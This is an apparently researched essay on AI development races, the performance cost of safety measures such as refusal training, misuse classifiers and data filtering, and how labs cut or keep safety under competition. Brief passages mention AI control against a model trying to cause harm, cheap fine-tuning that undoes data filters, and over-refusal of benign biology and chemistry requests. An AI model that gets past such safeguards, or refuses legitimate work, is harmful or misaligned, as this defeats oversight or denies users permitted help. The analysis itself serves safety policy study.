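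A legal limit on total risk would let each developer find the cheapest way to comply. Redwood Research thinks such a rule is unlikely to work for AI takeover. It expects companies to impose risks of around 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks governments that accepted this estimate would take much more drastic action than setting a limit. It would also distrust a company's assessment that put the risk below the limit. This is one reason it favours AI control, which means methods for preventing harm even from an AI system that is trying to cause it. Outsiders can evaluate these methods more reliably than a system's goals.

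Developers may also respond to a standard by changing something it doesn't cover. In Gan's racing model, if a rule makes the three labs use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent and leave none for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but by Gan's formulas it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent. If a common rule also covered research, the probability would be 4 percent.

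Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it can lower risk but does not slow the race.

### A weak standard for only one company

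A weak minimum safety standard can lower safety when one company builds on another's work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then brings the system to a safety level s₀, and the specialist raises it to s₁. In the simplest version, safety has no upper limit, revenue equals s₁, the generalist spends s₀² and the specialist spends (s₁ − s₀)².

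The table applies the paper's formulas to an even split of revenue.

| Minimum standard | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
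| 0.50 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety. If the specialist must reach a minimum of 0.40, it will do all the work itself if necessary, because selling a compliant product is still slightly profitable. The generalist can then stop investing and keep its half of the revenue. When revenue is split evenly, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety. As the minimum passes 0.375, the generalist's safety level jumps from 0.25 to 0, although its costs rise smoothly.

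Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak safety minimum backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies receive a share of the revenue. They expect the proof to extend to costs that rise with higher powers. The proof covers a model in which safety is the only attribute, but they also found backfiring in simulations that included performance. The result depends on the generalist moving first, having no minimum of its own and being able to count on the specialist to comply.

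Safety standards that apply to both companies solve the problem. In the last row, safety doubles and both payoffs rise. Each company would like the other to invest more in safety but cannot rely on a promise, so both may prefer a law that binds them both.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) finds no backfiring in a similar market. Its model has four stages:

1. A provider invests in the safety of its AI model.
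2. It negotiates a fee with each of several competing firms that want to use the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and this determines prices.

Accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety data, while each data point costs the same. The benefit of more data therefore diminishes but its price does not, and each firm invests

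k = max(0, K − N), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

N is the value of the provider's work, measured in units of the firm's own data. λ is the price of a data point. b is the size of accident costs, and β is how quickly data reduces them. A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. Investment is either zero or a positive amount at which its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost.

For example, let β = 1 and K = 10. The firm adds 6 if N is 4 and nothing if N is 12. A subsidy that lowers λ by 20 percent raises K to 11.2. With N unchanged, the firm then adds 7.2 in the first case and still adds nothing in the second. Higher fines for accidents also raise K, by raising b.

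A minimum standard for the firms never lowers total investment in this model. The paper attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to its treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events seems important because the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so if it leaves more safety work to the firms, its AI model is worth less to them and it earns a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the generalist's share of revenue is already fixed when it invests.

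The paper assumes perfect enforcement. A very strict standard could lead firms to reject the AI model or the provider to leave the market. The paper's economic model is a weak guide to AI races because it excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes a system less useful. In it, competition even tends to make firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since each firm pays for its own accidents.

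The same formula shows how outside safety work can crowd out a company's own. If a charity gives the first firm safety data worth 3 units, the firm cuts its own investment from 6 to 3 and total safety stays the same. The second firm invests nothing in safety, so the same data would add the full 3 units. The forum post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* makes a similar argument about AI companies. It assumes they fund safety until another dollar would earn as much in capability research. Under that assumption, outside work that the companies would have paid for anyway has roughly no effect. The post recommends funding work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as research on how to verify treaties.

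### Safety breakthroughs and risk compensation

Developers may also respond to better safety research by taking more risk. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) opens with Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe studied how companies respond to safety breakthroughs in a 2022 working paper on the safety–performance tradeoff. As Modeling Cooperation explains, a breakthrough makes a system safer at any given performance, but it also lets a company reach higher performance at the same risk. A company in the interior may use the breakthrough to outcompete its rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. A company at the performance boundary can't do this because further performance is prohibitively expensive, so the breakthrough lowers risk.

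Both cases occur in the earlier race where careless work may still turn out safe. A breakthrough in that race lowers the risk of disaster by the same percentage at every level of performance. The table compares the ratio contest with r = 1 and the logistic contest with m = 4.

| Risk at maximum performance | Performance, ratio | Chance of a safe outcome, ratio | Performance, logistic | Chance of a safe outcome, logistic |
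|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 33% | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 17% | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |

In the ratio contest, developers again offset the benefit of each safety breakthrough by raising performance until it reaches its maximum. Only breakthroughs after that point lower the risk. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern and concludes that safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety. If companies already show some restraint, only the largest improvements are sure to help.

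In the logistic contest, the first breakthrough makes the outcome more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation reports that total risk can also rise in the model of Trager and colleagues, but only if the breakthrough works at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. It calls both assumptions quite restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice. The logistic example suggests some caution about calling the result unlikely, since the logistic formula is common in race models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found a similar result, but there it arose because states could choose only among a few versions of a technology.

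Trager and colleagues' model also leaves out breakthroughs that push out the performance boundary. If these occurred, companies at the boundary would take some extra risk, though probably less than companies far from it.

In the additive race on a straight frontier, developers' response to a safety breakthrough depends on whether they were taking full precautions or none. Suppose a breakthrough lowers h, the risk from one developer's careless work, from 10 to 9 percent. At a prize of 24, neither developer takes precautions before or after, so their combined risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. At a prize of 19, both take full precautions before the breakthrough. The breakthrough lowers the switching point from 20 to 18, so both stop taking precautions and their combined risk rises from 0 to 18 percent.

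Better safety research can also make developers more cautious. When safety research in Gan's model is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, labs race at the maximum research share, and the risk of catastrophe is 89 percent. Raising productivity to the baseline would lower the risk to 81 percent if labs kept the same pace, but they also cut their research share to 50 percent, which lowers it to 75 percent. Above the baseline, labs respond to further improvements in the usual way, by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

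### Which recommendations depend on the shape

Research that reduces how much performance a careful developer gives up raises safety, or at least does not lower it, whether developers choose full, partial or no safety. If such research lowers k, the performance lost at full safety, from 1 to 0.8, the switching point in the additive race rises from 20 to 25, so developers with a prize of 24 return to full safety. On the concave frontier p = 1 − ks², their safety rises from 0.42 to 0.52. In the multiplicative ratio contest, the same change raises safety from 0.67 to 0.83. Research that makes careless systems less dangerous is less reliable, because it also weakens the reason to be careful. A funder could therefore ask whether a project would help a careful developer more than a careless one.

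The case for an enforced minimum safety standard doesn't depend on the frontier's shape, provided the standard exceeds what developers would choose and covers everyone who can shift the work to someone else. With a multiplicative payoff, two equal developers each expect half the prize multiplied by their common safety level, so both gain as the standard rises.

The case for small subsidies and small additions to research funding depends on the shape of the tradeoff. When developers choose partial safety, a government can start small and adjust. When they choose full safety or none, it needs to estimate how far they are from switching, which it can't infer from their current safety level.

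How long a subsidy has to last depends on why safety fell. In the tipping example, at g = 30, paying each developer slightly more than 6 for full precautions makes them the better choice even against a careless rival. The government can stop paying once both developers have switched, because each then prefers to keep its precautions as long as the other does. After an ordinary jump, developers would drop their precautions again as soon as the subsidy fell below the level that restored them.

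## What safeguards cost in performance: measurements on AI models

The effect of a small subsidy depends on the shape of the frontier, so it would help to know the shape of real frontiers. Researchers would need to measure safety and performance at three or more strengths of a safeguard, because two points are consistent with any shape.

The key quantity is the performance a developer gives up for each further point of safety, which rises only if the frontier is concave. A measured point may lie below the frontier, meaning that a better method would have given more performance at the same level of safety. Such a point is poor evidence about the frontier's shape.

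### Reasoning lost to safety training

Early research found that image classifiers lose accuracy when trained to resist deliberate attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of a safety tax to that work. Later studies found that training language models on human feedback can make them worse at translation and reading comprehension.

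Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the performance loss in three models that reason step by step before answering. They trained each model on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning, while DirectRefusal contains a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal. They then asked 1,000 harmful questions and counted the harmful answers. The table gives the results for their main model, s1.1-32B. The last column compares each row with the one above.

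| Safety training | Harmful answers | Mean score on three reasoning tests | Reasoning points lost per point of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 63.4 | – |
| SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3 | 0.24 |
| DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5 | 0.79 |

The two steps remove about the same amount of harm, but the second reduces reasoning performance more than three times as much, which is consistent with a concave frontier. From the first step to the second, the performance lost per unit of harm removed rises ninefold on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but only by a factor of 1.6 on AIME24, a competition paper with just 30 questions.

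For the other two models, Huang and colleagues give scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, marginal cost rises from 0.12 to 0.40. With LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4 and raised the share of harmful answers from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. SafeChain did worse than no safety training on both measures, so it can't be on the frontier. The two remaining points are too few to tell whether the frontier is linear or concave.

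The main weakness of this evidence is that SafeChain and DirectRefusal are different methods rather than two strengths of one method. DirectRefusal may damage reasoning because it trains a model to think briefly. Qwen-32B-instruct, the model from which s1.1-32B was built, scored 40.8 on reasoning and gave harmful answers 16.7 percent of the time. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B had a lower reasoning score than that. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data can improve the tradeoff, so brevity may not be the whole explanation. A better experiment would train copies of one model on increasing amounts of the same safety data.

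Later work suggests that part of the loss comes from how developers train for safety. According to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), ordinary training on example answers changes how a model writes the whole response, which disturbs its general reasoning. The paper instead trains the model on its own responses and concentrates the changes on the few words that determine whether it complies, which improved the tradeoff between safety and reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the loss as still significant despite many earlier attempts to remove it, and proposes a training method meant to preserve general abilities.

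### A straight line from one training method

The clearest linear tradeoff comes from AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as a system for updating patients' medication. Another AI model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut trained four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other in both orders, and for both at once. Each version came in two strengths.

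Across all of these versions, helpfulness fell in proportion to gains in safety. A straight line accounts for 77 percent of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for safety and helpfulness together produced just another point near that line.

This is weaker evidence for a linear frontier than it seems, because a high R² does not rule out curvature. A straight line fitted to the five points of the concave frontier in the first section's table has an R² of 0.92. Other models also score above Plaut's line. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both scored 2.60 for helpfulness, but GPT-4.1 scored 1.77 for safety and GPT-5.1 scored 2.51. An agent typically gets full marks on both scales if it looks up the missing information, finds a safe approach and then acts. Plaut's models did not learn this strategy, although their training data contained examples of it.

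A developer that knows no better method still faces the linear tradeoff. Plaut's models were small and far from the state of the art, and the study covers only one training method and one benchmark. Plaut also had much less data for training on both goals at once, which may be why that approach did no better.

The scores of the best ready-made models suggest a tradeoff with a different shape. Qwen 3 32B scored 2.81 for helpfulness and 1.73 for safety, GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 and 2.51, and GPT-5 scored 2.49 and 2.62. Moving from Qwen to GPT-5.1 loses 0.27 points of helpfulness per point of safety gained, and moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5 loses 1.0. But the two GPT models differ by only 0.11 on each scale, and Qwen 3 32B assigned all of these scores, including its own.

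### Refusals and misuse classifiers

Safeguards can also reduce performance by blocking harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Anthropic models refused to engage with biological sequences, including both toxins and benign sequences.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

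These figures come from three different models, so they may not lie on one frontier. If they do, benign refusals rise much faster at higher levels of toxin refusal. Opus refuses 0.09 percentage points of benign sequences for each point of toxins it refuses, while moving from Opus to Sonnet adds almost 5 points of benign refusals for each further point of toxin refusals. The confidence intervals for toxin refusals also overlap (64 to 85 percent for Opus and 74 to 88 for Sonnet), so Sonnet may be no safer than Opus and simply refuse more harmless work. *BioFirewall* also cautions that a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised the hazard.

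Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that such a system wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 26 percent of the harder chemistry questions from GPQA. At the same strength, the safeguard therefore barely affects ordinary users but greatly hinders research chemists, so the performance a developer loses depends on which of these users it is competing for.

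A developer can use more computing power instead of accepting more wrongful refusals. At the same level of robustness to attacks, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. But larger classifiers need more computation for every request they check, which a curve of safety against wrongful refusals leaves out. A full measurement would include both computation and wrongful refusals, for example by fixing the amount of computation and finding the lowest rate of wrongful refusals at each level of robustness.

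### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can vary the strength of filtering by removing more or less of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3 and 50 percent of the training text, and measured how well each model predicted medical and biological writing. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) reduced ability in biology less than removing whole documents did, so document filtering is below the safety–performance frontier.

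Each step toward a stricter training-data filter is likely to reduce performance more than the last. A developer first removes the text that its classifier is most confident is harmful. To catch more, it has to remove doubtful cases, and more of those are harmless. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses a keyword list to flag suspect documents and a classifier to keep the harmless ones. Switching off the classifier makes the filter stricter, but it also removes the harmless documents that the classifier would have kept.

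At a fixed setting, filtering can have very little effect on performance outside the filtered subject. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared training-data filters of several strengths in models that learn from protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Prediction error on viral proteins rose by roughly 0.4 units in models with 650 million parameters. On other proteins, it changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size, which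 is statistically indistinguishable from no change, so the safety–performance frontier is flat on this measure. In one test of protein structure, the filtered models did slightly better on non-viral proteins.

Whether the frontier is flat depends on what counts as safety. Anyone with the removed sequences could restore the lost ability by training the model further, which would cost $47 to $79 in computing time for the largest model. The effect of filtering also varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. Filtering out all viral proteins greatly reduced the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in retroviruses, but hardly changed it for the family that includes influenza.

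### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a filter of this kind on a commercial model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the filter solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81 percent.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability grew as a by-product of broader training. Moonshot traced it to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept general coding tasks. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts at each.

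The filter was meant to lower the hacking score. If that score measures danger, the fall of 9.5 points is a gain in safety, and the performance given up for it is whatever the model lost in other work. Part of the fall is still a loss to some customers, because security teams use the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

The available scores for other abilities don't isolate the filter's effect on them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 61.2 percent on an internal test of long coding projects, up from 55.95 percent for its predecessor, K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just below the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The filter evidently left the model competitive at coding. But K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3, which could have offset a loss of several points. Isolating the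 filter's effect would require the unfiltered version's coding scores, and finding the shape of the frontier would require testing at least one more filter strength.

The safety gain is also hard to judge. The filtered model is far more capable of attacks than K3, the unfiltered model it replaced, which solved only 33.3 percent of the hacking tasks. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent, so an attacker who finds Kimi's hacking ability reduced can download that model instead.

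### Blending model weights

Averaging the weights of two models makes it possible to measure many points between them with little compute. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this for Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, blending each model's versions from before and after instruction training with mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety on a test of toxic writing fell as the share of the earlier version rose, then levelled off at around 43 to 60 percent.

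If performance changed by equal steps along the blend, a developer starting from the earlier model would at first give up performance for almost no safety, and would gain most of the safety near the other end. The frontier would then be convex. Averaging weights can produce this shape, unlike splitting tasks between the two models, because the blend is a new model with its own behaviour.

When two models' weights are blended in equal steps, performance need not change in equal steps either. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) blended models that answer directly with models that reason at length. Accuracy and reasoning length changed slowly at first and then more abruptly, and some blends reached higher accuracy than the reasoning model while using shorter reasoning. The study didn't measure safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) did, and found that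 blending a model's weights from before and after training on a new task preserved more safety at a given level of task performance than several other methods.

### Where safety costs nothing

Some safety work has almost no effect on performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, to make it better aligned. The effect on general capabilities appeared marginal. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical tokens also made later training to refuse medical questions more effective. After that training, the filtered models refused about twice as many medical questions as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

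Many studies define the safety tax, the performance lost to safety training, in a way that hides gains. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer without weakening them, sets the tax at zero whenever reasoning stays the same or improves, so a gain of five points counts the same as no change. Researchers who present a new safety method also have a reason to choose tests on which it reduces performance only slightly.

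If some precautions don't reduce performance, a developer may choose partial safety rather than full safety or none, even when the rest of the frontier is straight. Suppose performance stays at 100 until safety reaches 0.4, then falls in a straight line to 20 at full safety. With an additive payoff, a developer chooses a safety level of 0.4 whenever it values full safety at more than zero and less than 133 points of performance. Competition can stop it from going further, but gives it no reason to drop the precautions that don't reduce performance. The frontier as a whole is concave because the performance lost per unit of added safety rises from zero to a constant.

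If precautions improve performance at first, the developer has even less reason to stop before the improvement ends. This may explain some of the safety work companies do under strong competition, but it also means such work is weak evidence that they would accept worse performance for safety.

### From benchmark scores to disasters

Race models measure safety as the chance of avoiding a disaster, while benchmarks usually measure the average share of safe answers. Converting the share into the chance can reverse the shape of the frontier. The table applies this conversion to the harmful-answer rates that Huang and colleagues found for s1.1-32B, assuming that an attacker makes several independent requests and that a single harmful answer is enough to cause a disaster.

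| Safety training | Mean reasoning score | No harmful answer in 1 request | In 10 requests | In 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 40% | 0.01% | About 0 |
| SafeChain | 56.3 | 69% | 2.5% | About 0 |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 99% | 92% | 45% |

The frontier is concave if safety means answering one request safely, but convex if it means answering ten requests safely in a row. Over ten requests, SafeChain lowers the reasoning score by 7 points and raises the chance of safety by 2.5 percentage points. Moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lowers the score by another 24 points and raises the chance of safety by another 90 percentage points. These percentages are only illustrative, because real requests are not independent and most harmful answers do no harm to the world at large. But with an additive payoff, the same measurements support partial safety under the first definition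 and all-or-nothing choices under the second.

Benchmarks can also measure the wrong thing, because a model's hazardous knowledge matters more than its refusal rate if an attacker can get past the refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence that some safety training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge. The blending experiment fits this evidence, since Qwen's score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 60 and 62 percent across all blends while its safety on the toxicity test varied.

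For severe risks, a safeguard may have little value until it passes a threshold. If an attacker has $1,000 to spend on restoring a dangerous ability, neither a filter that costs $80 to undo nor one that costs $800 gives any protection, even if the second reduces performance much more. Moonshot's stated aim is also a threshold. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the filter's 9.5 points matter a great deal if they bring Kimi below the frontier, but very little if Kimi would have been below it anyway.

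Huang and colleagues' safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so almost all of what it sacrificed was reasoning ability. A company that divides its budget between safety and capability has other losses, such as researchers' time or a later release. To compare these with lost performance, it needs to know how long regaining that performance would take. The upgrade from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro raised the score on long coding projects by 5.25 points, so a safeguard that lowered this score by one point would cancel about a fifth of the gain. For a company that upgrades often, that might mean a delay of weeks, but the same point could matter much more if it determined which of two rivals customers chose.

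Measuring the safety–performance frontier of a whole company would therefore require a different experiment, in which similar teams put different shares of the same budget into safety and then compete on the same tasks. Tuning a finished model leaves most of that budget fixed. It can show whether each further increase in one safeguard reduces performance by a constant or growing amount, but the company's frontier also depends on which safeguards it combines and what else it could have done with the money.

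## How AI developers cut or keep safety in practice

Nobody has run such an experiment on whole companies, so the main substitute is evidence of what companies do. The two accounts of how developers respond to competition make different predictions.

| What to look for | If developers choose full safety or none | If developers choose partial safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies compared at one time | Clusters near the two extremes | A spread of safety levels |
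| A company facing slightly more competition | No change, or a complete reversal | A small cut |
| The order in which it drops precautions | All together | Those that reduce performance most for the safety they add go first |
| A rival becomes a little more careful | Usually no response | A small adjustment |

The predictions in the first column can hold even if companies differ. If they switch at different points, some will have full safety and others none, but few will be in the middle. A multiplicative payoff leads to partial safety even on a straight frontier, so the predictions in the second column don't depend on a concave one. Evidence of partial safety therefore counts against the all-or-nothing prediction but doesn't show whether the frontier is straight or concave.

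### Differences of degree

In the July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23, Meta 1.06, Zhipu AI 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. The largest gap between adjacent scores was 0.54, so the companies were spread out rather than in two clusters.

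A company's average across 33 indicators can be middling even if it makes a yes-or-no decision on each one. But a company that dropped all its precautions together would score close to zero, so the middling scores are some evidence that companies don't make a single all-or-nothing choice about safety. The scores are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, the main subject of race models, because the companies clustered near the bottom on existential safety. No company scored above a D in that category, which includes plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans.

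The three companies with the best grades were also among the most capable, which loosely fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more capable developers take more precautions. However, companies score higher on the index if they publish what they do, and disclosure is less common in China, where the two lowest-scoring companies are based.

Testing time is easier to measure than overall safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week to check a new OpenAI model. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. This is one of the few cases where insiders directly linked a cut in safety work to competition.

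The cut in testing time was very large but not complete. With only two observations, we can't tell whether testing time fell all at once or a little with each model. The cut may also overstate the loss of safety, because OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

Companies also vary how much computing power and staff they give to safety, but they don't always provide what they promise, so their announcements can overstate their safety effort. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, for research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

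Developers also differ in how much outside scrutiny they allow. Anthropic gave staff from METR, an evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, each working within an agreed scope.

### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary.

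Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed that legislation initially require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would add. The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, since the company's other research continues, though the project thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about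 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the much smaller estimate, since six weeks is a long time between competing product launches but may hardly change when AI becomes dangerous.

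The contest in Gan's racing model gives a rough idea of what a company would give up by taking a precaution. With Gan's value for decisiveness, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The table applies this figure to one of three evenly matched labs, assuming only that lab takes the precaution. For waiting periods, the table uses the delay to the automation of white-collar work, which is close to the finish line in Gan's model.

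| Precaution | Delay | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.3% |
| Training delay, as the AI Futures Project estimates it | 2 to 3 days | 33.2% |
| Training delay, if the whole six weeks is lost | 6 weeks | 31.1% |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 31.8% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 26% to 28% |

By this calculation, Anthropic gave up at most a few percentage points, as one would expect from a developer that chooses partial safety. However, the value for decisiveness is illustrative, and a company might lose customers or investors in ways the model does not include.

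The waiting period is unusual because a company can set it to any length, much like the safety level in a race model. The AI Futures Project estimates that each day of waiting delays white-collar automation by about 2 days for a 14-day wait and about 1.7 to 1.8 days for a 60- to 90-day wait. If the two estimates rest on comparable assumptions, the total delay is roughly proportional to the length of the wait. Whether the safety–performance frontier is straight or concave then depends on how much safety each extra day adds. It is concave if researchers find the worst problems in the first two weeks, but it could be convex if a dangerous flaw takes two months to find, because most of the benefit would come late.

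Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the training delay was a real sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had already finished training one set of models and would use the time for later stages of developing them. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision would show how much the delay changed its plans.

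In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees only in part in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice. A mixed record like this fits partial safety better than full safety or none, but neither writer measures how much Anthropic gave up.

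### Decisions to release or hold back

Release decisions look more like all-or-nothing choices. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI held back that model entirely but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer for a new flagship than originally planned. Holding back one model and releasing the next were both yes-or-no decisions, but together they produced a delay that could have been shorter or longer.

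Anthropic also made a yes-or-no decision when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. The pause sets one precaution to its maximum and leaves others unchanged, because Anthropic can still develop models and use them internally. It therefore reduces the risk that customers will misuse a new model, but does little about the risk that the model itself will cause harm inside the company. The 14-day wait limits one internal use.

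Company safety frameworks tie many of these decisions to capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release. At "Critical" capability, it needs them during development as well. Such a rule can sharply increase safeguards when a model's capability rises only slightly, whereas the all-or-nothing argument concerns a sudden drop in safety as competition tightens.

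A pass mark also allows partial safety, because staff have to judge which tests to run, how hard to try to break the safeguards, and what counts as sufficient. A company under pressure could spend a week instead of a month checking whether a model has crossed the threshold. Safety would then decline gradually without any change to the written rule.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some frameworks state in advance how the company may respond to less careful competitors. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

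This is a plan for a partial cut in safety. The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safety level that rises and falls with the rival's. If every developer followed the same rule, none of them could start a series of cuts, since each would have to stay above the others' level. But one developer without such a rule could lead the rest to lower their safety towards its own level.

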